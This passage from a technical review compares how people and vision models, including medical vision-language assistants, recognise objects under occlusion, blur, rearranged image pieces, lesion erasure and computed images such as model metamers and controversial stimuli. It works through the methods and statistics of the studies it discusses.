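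Three older networks showed this pattern even though their accuracy did not differ detectably from people's. Training on distorted images reduced the overall imbalance, in some cases to the human level, but did not make networks spread their mistakes as widely as people do. A network can therefore match human accuracy on distorted images while making quite different mistakes.

#### When the question is about the hidden part

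People still do better than models on questions about what the covering hides. Liu and colleagues covered things in real photographs with computer-generated objects, so they knew exactly what was hidden. They asked, for instance, how many tyres a partly hidden truck had, or which of four descriptions fitted the whole of a partly hidden sign. Three volunteers averaged 90%, the best of 22 models (Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored 62%, and guessing would have scored 35%.

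The gap was widest in estimating how much of an object was hidden, where people scored 79% and the best model scored 33%. Models usually underestimated the hidden portion. Their average accuracy in describing partly hidden objects fell from 57% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 37% when at least two-fifths was.

More recently, *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested people and models on counting the cubes in towers that partly hid one another. People were right 69% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-5.5 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 5. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

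Naming a covered object is therefore a different skill from working out what is behind the covering. A model can name a truck from one visible corner, or from the road, without representing the rest of it. Success at naming is thus weak evidence that a model completes objects as people do. These experiments don't prove that the models that beat people at naming relied on such cues, because they used different models and images from the naming experiments.

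Occlusion is still a useful test, but covering objects to expose a fragile model may now mainly impair the people in the comparison. A better experiment would cover the object and the background separately and measure how much each judge's performance drops. If covering the background hurts only the model, the model was relying on background information that the people did not need.

### Two objects made from the same pieces

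Covering an object removes some of its parts and disrupts its overall form. Shuffling an image's tiles keeps all the parts, but they no longer form an object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* avoids both problems by using images whose pieces form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another. The same 16 square pieces might make a wolf or an elephant, just as the same letters can spell "listen" or "silent".

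The images come from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, the model estimates what noise to remove to turn the picture into, for example, a wolf. It makes a second estimate for the same picture with its pieces rearranged, this time to turn it into an elephant. The researchers put the second estimate back into the original arrangement, add it to the first and use the sum to update the picture. After many steps, the picture resembles a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

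The final test has 72 pairs of pictures, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A judge scores only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

A judge that ignored how the pieces were arranged would give both pictures the same answer. It could get at most one right, so it would score 0 however well it recognised fur or ears. Random guessing would score (1/9)², or about 1%.

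| Model | What it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 17% |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs, in patches of 33 pixels | 6% |

Among the 86 networks tested, the highest scorers were transformers trained on captions or without labels. They scored nearly as well as people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted these scores poorly. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels were right on 75% and 76% of ImageNet photographs, but SigLIP was right on 78% of the anagram pairs and the other transformer on only 24%.

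BagNet served as a control. Rearranging the pieces changes what appears along their edges, so a network might identify the animal from the joins without using its overall form. BagNet uses only small patches, some of which straddle the joins, and it scored close to chance. The joins alone are evidently not enough to identify the animal, at least for that kind of network.

The researchers also examined how DINOv2 reached its answers. A transformer divides an image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from the others. The score fell sharply when each patch could use only its near neighbours, especially in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant ones. DINOv2 therefore needs to combine information from widely separated parts of the picture, which is stronger evidence of sensitivity to overall form than a high score alone.

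A low score is harder to interpret, because a network could use overall form well but find the painted style unfamiliar. If it recognised each picture only half the time, it would get both right in about a quarter of pairs, much like the transformer trained on labels. This explanation is less likely for ResNet-50, because even its last layer represented two different animals made from the same pieces as more alike than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. EVA-CLIP's later layers showed the opposite pattern, with the two pictures of the same animal more alike.

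#### A high shape bias without a sense of the whole

Training networks on repainted photographs, or on images altered to fool them, greatly raised their shape-bias scores (see the previous section) but hardly changed their anagram scores. These networks may have learned to ignore texture without learning to use the overall arrangement.

Masking the background texture in the cue-conflict images raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on repainted photographs did, although the networks had not changed. An increase in shape bias can therefore come from removing some texture from the test images rather than from a change in how a network recognizes objects.

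Across the 86 networks, those with higher anagram scores also tended to rely more on the object and less on the background (a correlation of 0.76). This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' explanation for the models' success on covered objects, but they could both be right if models use the object when it is visible and the background when it isn't. In that case, reliance measured on clear images would poorly predict reliance on damaged ones.

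### Putting distortions on one scale

Distortions of different kinds are hard to compare, because the settings alone don't show whether a given amount of blur is as severe as covering half an object. Researchers often average over all the strengths of a distortion, or choose strengths that look about equal. Xu and colleagues instead measured severity by how much worse people did with each distortion.

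They used existing laboratory data on photographs from 16 categories, with 65 combinations of distortion and strength and four people for each. They first converted each person's accuracy, a, into its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of being right:

l = ln(a / (1 − a))

This makes a small drop near 100% count for more than the same drop near 50%, which reduces the ceiling problem described at the start of the report. They then calculated an effect size called Glass's delta:

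Δ = (mean l on distorted images − mean l on undistorted images) / standard deviation of l on undistorted images

On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If four people each score 75% on blurred images, their odds of being right are 3 to 1, so the logit is ln 3, or 1.10, and Δ = (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7. If they each score 50% on noisy images, the logit is 0 and Δ is about −7.6. The noisy images are therefore further from normal for people than the blurred ones, whatever the filter settings.

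Dividing by the spread on undistorted images puts every distortion on the same scale. Using each distortion's own spread instead would make distortions on which people varied widely seem milder than they were.

The scores fell into four groups. In the easiest, people did about as well as on undistorted images. Their scores dropped moderately in the next group, which Xu and colleagues call near, and dropped a lot in the third, which they call far. In the hardest group people were only guessing, so Xu and colleagues left it out when comparing people with models.

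People's confusions between categories depended more on how difficult a distortion was than on its kind. They were more alike for two different distortions of similar difficulty than for a mild and a severe version of the same distortion. Averaging over all strengths of blur therefore mixes different patterns of human error.

#### The ranking of models changes

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models with people on two measures. Error consistency measures whether two judges fail on the same images. Misclassification agreement measures how often, beyond chance, two judges give the same wrong answer on images they both got wrong. The researchers averaged the two measures for each model and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. If a model averages 0.3 and pairs of people average 0.5, the model's ratio is 0.6.

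| | Closest to people | Further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate difficulty | Models trained on images with text; convolutional networks | Transformers |
| High difficulty | Models trained on images with text; transformers | Convolutional networks |

A convolutional network may seem more human-like than a transformer on slightly damaged photographs and less so on badly damaged ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that under mild damage, texture and outline indicate the same answers, so a network that uses texture can make mistakes similar to those of a person who uses outline. Severe damage often destroys fine texture, and the network and the person then make different mistakes.

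Training data could account for the advantage of the models trained with text in the table, because they were trained on far larger collections than the standard set of labelled photographs used for the convolutional networks and most of the transformers. The comparison between families is also less clean because Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the nine transformers.

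#### Why unmatched difficulty misleads

Suppose model A has an error consistency with people of 0.40 on mildly damaged images and 0.10 on severely damaged ones, whatever the type of damage, while model B has 0.30 and 0.25. A researcher who tests mild blur and severe noise will find that A is closer to people under blur and B is closer under noise. The same reversal would appear with two strengths of blur, so it isn't evidence that A handles fine detail in a more human way. An average over both conditions would depend on how many mild and severe images the researcher included.

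Everybody guesses on images that are impossible to recognize, so every model's agreement with people on them is close to zero. Including many of these images is also a problem because it makes all models look equally unlike people.

Part of this objection applies to Li and colleagues' results. They made the strongest version of each distortion so hard that either people or one reference model could only guess, but this didn't make the distortions equally hard for people. The average person scored 71% on glitched images and 29% on images with stickers. It is still fair to compare a person with a model on the same distortion, but riskier to conclude that a model is more human-like on one distortion than on another.

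However, making perturbations equally hard for people doesn't make them equally hard for the model. A large gap in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be, so the near-zero agreement between some convolutional networks and people under heavy blur and noise may partly reflect the networks' low accuracy. A fuller comparison would also adjust the perturbation strength for each model until its accuracy matched that of people. People and models would then see different images, so this test should supplement the one on identical images.

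### How well people agree with one another

In Xu and colleagues' data, one person's error on an image was a better predictor of another person's error than almost any model's error was. The gap was smaller for the choice of wrong answer (misclassification agreement), and at moderate difficulty several models came close to the human level.

Agreement between people, which is used as a ceiling for models, varies with the distortion. It fell most under severe blur and when only fine detail remained. Each condition had four people, so each estimate of the ceiling rests on six pairs of people. The ratio of a model's agreement to that ceiling is therefore uncertain, even if the model's agreement is well measured.

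Li and colleagues' data can't provide such a ceiling, because no two people saw the same image. They found error consistencies of roughly 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, and concluded that the two use different strategies. That may be right, but we can't tell how much of the shortfall is specific to models without knowing how well two people would have agreed. Tousi and colleagues did measure agreement between people. No network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other on which categories were hard, and the best two networks reached about half the human level of agreement on which categories were confused.

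The best recent assistants have reached the ceiling on identifying objects from silhouettes, a task on which networks of the 2010s did much worse than people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes from the texture experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, and compared the models with the ten people who originally judged the images. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four had an error consistency with people that matched the average between two people.

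| Judge | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored above the human figure of 0.49, but this does not make it more human than people. The human figure is an average over pairs that ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, and the most typical participant had an error consistency of 0.62 with the other nine. Eighty images are too few to rank models with confidence, and the highest of 45 noisy scores is likely to be somewhat too high.

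Unequal accuracies limit error consistency, so it is not quite as free to vary as Athreya and Malladi argue. With a judge who is right on 72% of images, a judge who is right on 78% can reach an error consistency of at most about 0.84, and one who is right on 85% can reach at most about 0.62. The most accurate models therefore had less room to match people. But this can't explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose accuracies were close. If that gap holds up on more images, a newer version of a model can be slightly more accurate than its predecessor but much less like people in the mistakes it makes.

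## Blurred mammograms and X-ray cues that doctors cannot see

Checking a model's reading of a medical scan takes an expert and sometimes a biopsy. Makino and colleagues blurred mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to test whether radiologists and neural networks use the same features to find cancer. Blurring hurt the performance of both on one kind of lesion but only that of the networks on the other, although a retraining test makes this difference harder to interpret.

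### Ten radiologists and nine levels of blur

Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Each exam had at least four images, showing both breasts from two angles. Each time a radiologist opened an exam, it appeared at a blur level chosen at random from nine, including no blur. Makino and colleagues describe the strength of the other eight by a wavelength on the breast, from 0.17 to 4 millimetres. At the strongest level, a pattern that repeats every 4 millimetres keeps 61% of its contrast, and one that repeats every 2 millimetres keeps 14%.

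Each radiologist read each exam only once, because someone who had already seen it sharp might remember it. The networks don't remember earlier exams, so Makino and colleagues ran them on every exam at all nine levels. They trained five copies of each of two network designs. One design zooms in on suspicious regions but processes a single image at a time, while the other combines the different views but doesn't zoom in. Radiologists do both. The conclusions were the same for both designs, which makes them less likely to stem from either limitation.

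The study analysed microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions separately. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. The soft tissue lesions were masses, asymmetries and distortions of the normal tissue pattern, which usually spread over a larger area.

### Why the design needed a statistical model

A radiologist who saw each exam at one blur level out of nine left eight-ninths of the possible readings blank. By chance, the hardest cancers or the most cautious radiologists might have ended up at the same level, and a simple average would then blame the blur. Makino and colleagues dealt with this by modelling each reading as the sum of four effects:

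Pr(reader r calls case n malignant at blur level s) = σ(b_g + μ_n + γ_s,g + ν_r,g)

Here g is the kind of lesion, b_g is the general tendency to call that kind malignant, μ_n is how suspicious the particular case looks, γ_s,g is the effect of the blur, and ν_r,g is how much the reader differs from the others. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the sum into a probability.

Suppose the other three terms add up to 1 for a cautious radiologist and 2 for a less cautious one, and that the blur effect is −1. The cautious radiologist's probability of calling the case malignant falls from 73% to 50%, and the other's falls from 88% to 73%. The drops differ by 8 points, but in the model both come from the same blur effect. This avoids some of the trouble with comparing percentage points near the top of the scale.

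The fitted γ shows whether blur makes readers less inclined to call a lesion malignant, regardless of whether they are right. To measure correctness, Makino and colleagues used the model to fill in the missing readings. They then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how well the predictions separated cancers from other cases. This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two groups' predictions, and it runs from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

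The model assumes that a given blur affects all radiologists alike. If two of the ten relied heavily on fine detail and the rest did not, the analysis would show only a weak average effect.

### What blur did to each kind of lesion

The table summarises how blur affected the separation of cancers from other cases.

| | Radiologists | Networks trained on sharp images | Networks trained on blurred images |
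|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | Worse | Worse | Still worse, mainly under severe blur |
| Soft tissue lesions | Almost unchanged | Worse | Almost unchanged |

For microcalcifications, mild blur steadily lowered the radiologists' performance while the networks' stayed level, which suggests that the networks were not simply more fragile. Under severe blur, the radiologists' performance levelled off while the networks' declined.

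In their 2020 preprint, Makino and colleagues took those differing curves as evidence that the networks used different fine detail from radiologists even for microcalcifications. They also called the detail the networks used for soft tissue lesions "clearly spurious". In the published version, they call the microcalcification result inconclusive and drop the word "spurious". Both changes were justified, since a feature that radiologists ignore may still be a real sign of disease.

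Makino and colleagues also tested which parts of the image contained the fine detail that the networks used. Seven radiologists read 120 of the exams without blur and, in each breast they judged malignant, drew up to three small boxes per view around the most suspicious areas. The researchers then blurred only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole image. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring everything, while blurring the inside reduced it less. For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes had about the same effect as mild blur everywhere, so the networks and the radiologists seem to have relied on much the same areas for these lesions.

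### How pooling the lesions hid the difference

When Makino and colleagues combined the two kinds of lesion, radiologists and networks appeared about equally robust to blur. They call this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are merged. The invented numbers below show how a pattern can disappear. Each cell gives the number of cancers found in sharp images, then in blurred ones.

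| | 50 microcalcifications | 50 soft tissue lesions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 40 → 28 | 40 → 40 | 80 → 68 |
| Networks | 40 → 34 | 40 → 34 | 80 → 68 |

Both judges lose 12 cancers overall. The radiologists lose all of theirs among the microcalcifications, whereas the networks lose six of each kind.

A full reversal requires the two judges to see different mixes of cases. Suppose blur lowers radiologists' scores by 20 points on microcalcifications and not at all on soft tissue lesions, and lowers networks' scores by 25 and 5 points respectively. The radiologists are more robust on both. But if microcalcifications make up 80% of the radiologists' cases and only 20% of the networks', the radiologists lose 16 points overall and the networks lose 9. This could not have happened in the mammogram experiment, where everyone read the same exams, but it easily could where people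 review only the cases that are difficult for a model.

Splitting the data helps only if the researchers choose the right groups. Makino and colleagues chose theirs using medical knowledge, but they had to combine three soft tissue abnormalities because they had too few of each. If radiologists need fine detail to see the thin lines of a distortion but not to see a mass, analyzing them together would not reveal this difference.

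### Retraining as a control for unfamiliar images

The networks had learned only from sharp mammograms, so their drop in performance on blurred ones might have come from distribution shift. Makino and colleagues therefore trained new networks on images with the same blur as the test images. This training should restore most of the lost performance if the blurred images were only unfamiliar, but it cannot bring back information that the task requires if the blur destroyed it.

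For microcalcifications, the new networks still did worse as the blur increased, so the blur had removed useful information. For soft tissue lesions, they separated cancers from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The original networks had evidently come to depend on fine detail that they didn't need for these lesions.

This weakens the claim that radiologists and networks use different features for soft tissue lesions. Makino and colleagues attribute the original networks' drop mainly to distribution shift, yet they conclude that those networks relied on fine detail that radiologists ignore. Retraining produces a different network, so we can't learn from it whether the original networks treated that detail as a sign of cancer. The original networks may have used fine detail where the retrained ones learned to use broad shapes, or both may have used broad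 shapes and the unfamiliar blur may have disrupted how the originals processed them.

The test with the boxes does not settle this, because it used only the original networks. The boxes were small, so blurring everything outside them made far more of the image unfamiliar to the networks than blurring the inside did.

Whichever explanation is right, the result matters to a hospital that uses one of the original networks. A slightly blurred mammogram, perhaps from a patient who moved, could cause the network to misjudge a soft tissue lesion without affecting the reading of the radiologist who checks it. The experiment is better evidence of this risk than of what the networks relied on.

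### How few cancers there were

Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts contained cancer. There were 26 malignant microcalcifications, and Makino and colleagues count 30 malignant soft tissue cases when they explain their grouping. Ten radiologists therefore made 300 readings of malignant soft tissue lesions, or about 33 at each level of blur.

That is little evidence that blur had almost no effect on them. If radiologists catch 60% of these cancers and we treat the readings as independent, the difference between one blur level and no blur has a standard error of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 33), or about 12 percentage points. A real loss of 20 points could be mistaken for noise. Combining all eight blurred levels reduces the standard error only to about 9 points, because all eight are compared with the same 33 or so unblurred readings.

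However, the same method did detect an effect of blur on radiologists for microcalcifications, with slightly fewer cancers to work from. So the method could detect a loss, and the loss on soft tissue lesions was probably smaller, though the data do not show that it was zero.

### Radiologists can use fine detail too

Other experiments make it doubtful that radiologists ignore fine detail outside the lesion. They can often tell at a glance that a mammogram is abnormal before they could point to anything wrong. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, cite an earlier experiment, led by Evans, on these half-second impressions. It measured performance by d′:

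d′ = z(share of abnormal cases flagged) − z(share of normal cases flagged)

The function z converts a percentage to a position on a normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. Radiologists scored a d′ of 1.06 on ordinary mammograms, 0.96 without the coarse structure and only 0.26 without the fine detail. Someone who favours neither answer would be right about 70%, 68% and 55% of the time with these scores.

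Raat and Evans showed 34 radiologists mammograms with the coarse structure filtered out and the remaining detail brightened. Of the 120 mammograms in each block, 60 were normal, 20 had obvious cancers and 20 had subtle ones. The other 20 showed no visible cancer but came from women who developed it within three years. The mildest filter raised d′ by 0.65 on these early mammograms but had no detectable effect on the obvious or subtle cancers.

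The brightening may explain some of the gain, since Raat and Evans did not test brightened mammograms with their coarse structure intact. The second-strongest filter also helped with the early mammograms, but the next weaker filter lowered overall performance, even though it removed less. Raat and Evans suggest that a band of unhelpful detail lies between the two filters' cut-offs. However, a different group of 13 to 21 radiologists saw each filter, so differences between the groups could also have contributed.

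Raat and Evans did not test a model, and their readers glanced at the images for half a second, while those in the blur experiment could take their time. Still, their result shows that fine detail can carry information about cancer even when no lesion is visible. A network that responds to detail outside the marked areas might therefore be detecting a real sign of disease.

### Recovering a patient's race from an X-ray

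In other cases, models can extract information that radiologists do not know how to see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays (guessing would give 0.5), including X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. They scored up to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

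Gichoya and colleagues then trained networks to predict race from filtered chest X-rays. Networks given only coarse structure did well until the images were heavily degraded. Networks given only fine detail did well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the image was an X-ray. Networks could also predict race, to some extent, from images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and they usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with the whole.

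The information is evidently spread over the image at many scales, so removing any one part makes little difference. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the features responsible. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Disease may still explain more than these figures suggest, since a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. However, balancing the data may have affected training in other ways.

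Gichoya and colleagues trained a separate network for each filter, so these experiments resemble the retraining control more than the original blur test. They measured how much information about race survived the filtering, not which features a network trained on ordinary X-rays would use. The team did not formally test radiologists, so the claim that people can't do this task is based on a widespread belief in radiology and the team's own impressions of the filtered images.

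A model that can recognise race may not use it in a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which diagnostic models performed worse for some racial groups, and suggest that those models used race. Their own experiments did not test this, but they show that a diagnostic model could use race without a reviewer being able to tell from the image. The reviewer would need to compare the model's errors across groups of patients.

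### Medical assistants tested without the image

Vision-language models may also barely use the scan. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested this by deleting the images from 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without them. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them; guessing would have scored 20%. The older GPT-4o scored 3% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the better response.

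In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that four leading models from 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images. The models often described the missing images in detail. The researchers also trained a small language model on the text of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same benchmark.

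Deleting the image shows what a model does without one, but not whether it uses an image when it has one, since a model that guesses well without an image might also read images carefully. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) swaps images instead. Suppose a model correctly says that an X-ray shows pneumonia. If the model uses the image, its answer should stay the same when the X-ray is replaced by that of another patient with pneumonia, and change when the new patient doesn't have it.

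Gemma-4-26B, one of eight openly available systems in the test, changed 54% of its correct answers when the replacement image had the opposite diagnosis and 22% when it had the same one. It was therefore using the image, but it kept nearly half of its correct answers when the opposite diagnosis made them wrong. For Mistral-Small-4, the figures were 15% and 14%, so its answers hardly depended on the diagnosis. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question.

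#### Radiologists and models with the same region covered

Lotfinia and colleagues also had radiologists read altered images, so theirs is the most direct comparison of people and medical AI assistants so far. On 200 unaltered X-rays, half of them with the finding in question, two radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, and the eight systems were right 50% to 73% of the time. The systems that used the image were about as good as the radiologists at recognising a finding that was present, but they raised false alarms on 40% to 49% of the X-rays without it.

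The researchers then blacked out the area that a radiologist had earlier marked as showing the finding. This changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of the other's. It changed between 21% and 28% of the correct answers from each of the three vision-language models that used the image. By this measure, each model was closer to both radiologists than the radiologists were to each other.

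That similarity is weak evidence that they used the same features. The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the image if the black rectangle hid what they needed, so their answers partly reflect how much evidence lay elsewhere. Many of the marked areas were also poor. Two radiologists checked 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did. The same worry applies to the mammogram boxes, because radiologists may not mark everything they use.

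The models' confidence did not indicate whether they had used the marked area. On average, it was slightly lower for correct answers that changed when the area was covered than for those that did not. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, describe a similar problem with degraded images. They cite a test of 40 medical models in which accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high, much as people stayed confident about altered deepfake videos. In their own experiment, they gave the medical model MedGemma the option of saying it couldn't tell. They added blur or noise until its share of confident, correct answers was no higher than it would get by always giving the most common answer. At that point, it still chose a diagnosis in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the images and the type of damage.

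#### Erasing only the lesion

The systems that Lotfinia and colleagues tested were well behind the best available. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine recent commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with a more selective perturbation. Software erased a lesion from a scan and filled the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, it made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the same scan and left the lesion alone. The main measure compares the two:

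evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images where the model denies the finding − share of control images where it denies the finding

A referral to a doctor counts as a denial. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that detects only the editing, because it treats both images alike. A model that relies only on the lesion would score close to 1.

The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They were right on 83% to 89% of the images with lesions, but still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. On untouched images without a lesion, they reported one 9% to 31% of the time. When Gurram and colleagues replaced the scan with a plain grey image, no model reported a finding and all of them returned a request for a better image. A test that only removed the scan would therefore have suggested that these models' answers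 depend on the image, but would have missed how often those answers depend on something other than the lesion.

Some of the erasures were incomplete. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, checked 36 of the edited ones and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they judged clear, the models reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Leftover traces visible to specialists therefore don't explain all of the models' reports, though the models might detect traces that specialists miss.

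After the polyp was erased, the models still reported a polyp in 27% of cases when asked about one, and reported an abnormality in 52% when asked about any abnormality. Some of the answers to the broader question may have been correct, because the image could have contained something else abnormal.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on erased and control images. In the main test, it reported only 10% of the erased lesions as present, and it was about as accurate as the commercial models on images with lesions. But on unedited pairs of frames from the same colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than it had before this training, so the improvement on altered images did not carry over to ordinary ones. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs, including pairs from a hospital whose images were not in its training data.

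## Images built to separate what people see from what a model sees

Researchers can compute an image for one particular network by adjusting the pixels until people and the network respond to it differently. They don't need to guess beforehand which cue matters. A blur filter, by contrast, alters an image the same way whichever judge will see it.

### Images that a network treats like a photograph

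Two lights can contain different wavelengths and still look the same colour, because they stimulate the eye's receptors equally. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made an equivalent for networks. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same response in a chosen layer of a network. They made each one in five steps:

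1. Give the network a photograph, say of a dog, and record A, the list of numbers that the chosen layer produces.
2. Give it an image of random noise and record the list A′ from the same layer.
3. Calculate the mismatch between the two lists.
4. Work out how changing each pixel of the noise would affect the mismatch, and adjust the pixels slightly to reduce it. The network itself stays fixed.
5. Repeat this 24,000 times.

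mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3), the mismatch is 1/5, or 0.2.

Each layer uses only the output of earlier layers, so once the chosen layer matches, all later layers match too and the network labels the image "dog". Layers before the chosen one may respond quite differently to the two images. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if it matched the photograph far better than random pairs of pictures matched each other and the network gave both the same label.

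People then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would score 6%. With ordinary photographs, they were right at least roughly 89% of the time. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photograph, and people recognised them too. For all ten of the standard vision networks in the main experiments, recognition fell as the match moved to later layers and was close to chance at the latest ones. Many of the late-layer images looked like plain noise. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar result, with late-layer metamers that sounded like noise.

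Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, people and other networks tended to recognise the same metamers. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to each network rather than a general difference between people and machines.

### What the network ignores

If a layer recorded only an image's average brightness, all equally bright images would be metamers for that layer. Similarly, the matched layer records almost nothing of what makes the photograph look like a dog and the metamer look like noise, so the network's answer does not depend on the difference that people rely on.

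The network may still use the dog's outline. Suppose a layer adds up the strength of two cues, and the photograph has 3 units of outline and 1 of fine detail, for a total of 4. An image with no outline and 4 units of detail also produces 4, so it is a metamer. Yet removing only the outline from the photograph would cut the response from 4 to 1. The optimisation can make up for a missing cue by exaggerating another, while a selective perturbation leaves the other cues unchanged.

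Texture bias does not explain the result either. Feather and colleagues tested networks that had been trained on repainted photographs to make them favour shape, and people found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise.

People might have metamers of their own that nobody else would recognise. Researchers can't test this by applying the same procedure to a person, because it requires detailed access to the brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to training and design made networks' metamers more recognisable, so a recognition system need not have such strong quirks. People could still have them, though. A newer method, *MAME*, uses human feedback to search for metamers.

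Passing the test would also prove little, because a program that just copied its input would pass without recognising anything. Its only metamers would be near-copies of the photograph.

### Images on which two networks disagree

Two accurate networks give mostly the same answers on ordinary images, even if they use different cues. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) therefore computed images that made two networks disagree as strongly as possible, and asked people what they saw.

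Suppose network A should see a 3 and network B a 7. Each network gives a separate probability, p, for each digit, and the score for the image is the smallest of four numbers:

controversy = min{ p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

If, for one image, network A gives 95% to a 3 and 10% to a 7, while network B gives 80% to a 7 and 30% to a 3, the image's score is the lowest of 0.95, 0.90 (1 − 0.10), 0.80 and 0.70 (1 − 0.30). That score, 0.70, is just below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. The search starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. A person who looks at the resulting image can't agree with both networks, so their answer counts against at least one.

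Golan and colleagues applied the method to nine networks that classify handwritten digits and seven that classify small photographs. Thirty people judged 820 digit images and another 60 judged the photographs, rating how likely each category was to be present. They could rate every category zero.

Images built to compare two ordinary classifiers often looked meaningless to people, which counted against both networks. Even a network that had trained on pictures without digits classified some of these images as digits. The networks that best predicted people's ratings had learned what their training images look like as well as how to tell categories apart. None of them predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

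The networks' ranking changed on ordinary test images, so which network seems most human depends on the images used. The digit network that did best overall predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits less well than the standard classifiers did, and a standard classifier also came first on ordinary photographs.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* applied the same idea to faces, with 864 participants. Its six networks shared a design but were trained differently, for example to identify people, classify objects or work out the three-dimensional shape and lighting behind a picture. Participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs by how different the two faces in each looked.

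No network predicted people's arrangements reliably better than another when the faces were randomly chosen, computer-generated and seen from the front. When face pairs were chosen to make the networks disagree, two of the six did clearly worse than the others. Both had been trained only on synthetic faces, one to identify them and the other to compress and reconstruct them. Over all the conditions, three networks tied for best, one from each of the three kinds of training above. None of the networks predicted people's arrangements as well as people predicted one another's.

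#### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

People and networks can also be compared on images that lie between two categories. For *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 300 pictures that range from mostly duck to mostly rabbit. They estimated the mixture at which people would be equally likely to answer "duck" or "rabbit", and did the same for each of eight classifiers.

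People switched to "rabbit" near the even mixture, while the classifiers generally switched earlier. If a person switches at 50% rabbit and a classifier at 40%, for example, they will mostly disagree on pictures between those points and agree on the rest. The even mixture depends on how the generator represents the two words, so it isn't a neutral standard, and the gap between people and classifiers is more informative than either's distance from it.

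### Small changes that people barely notice

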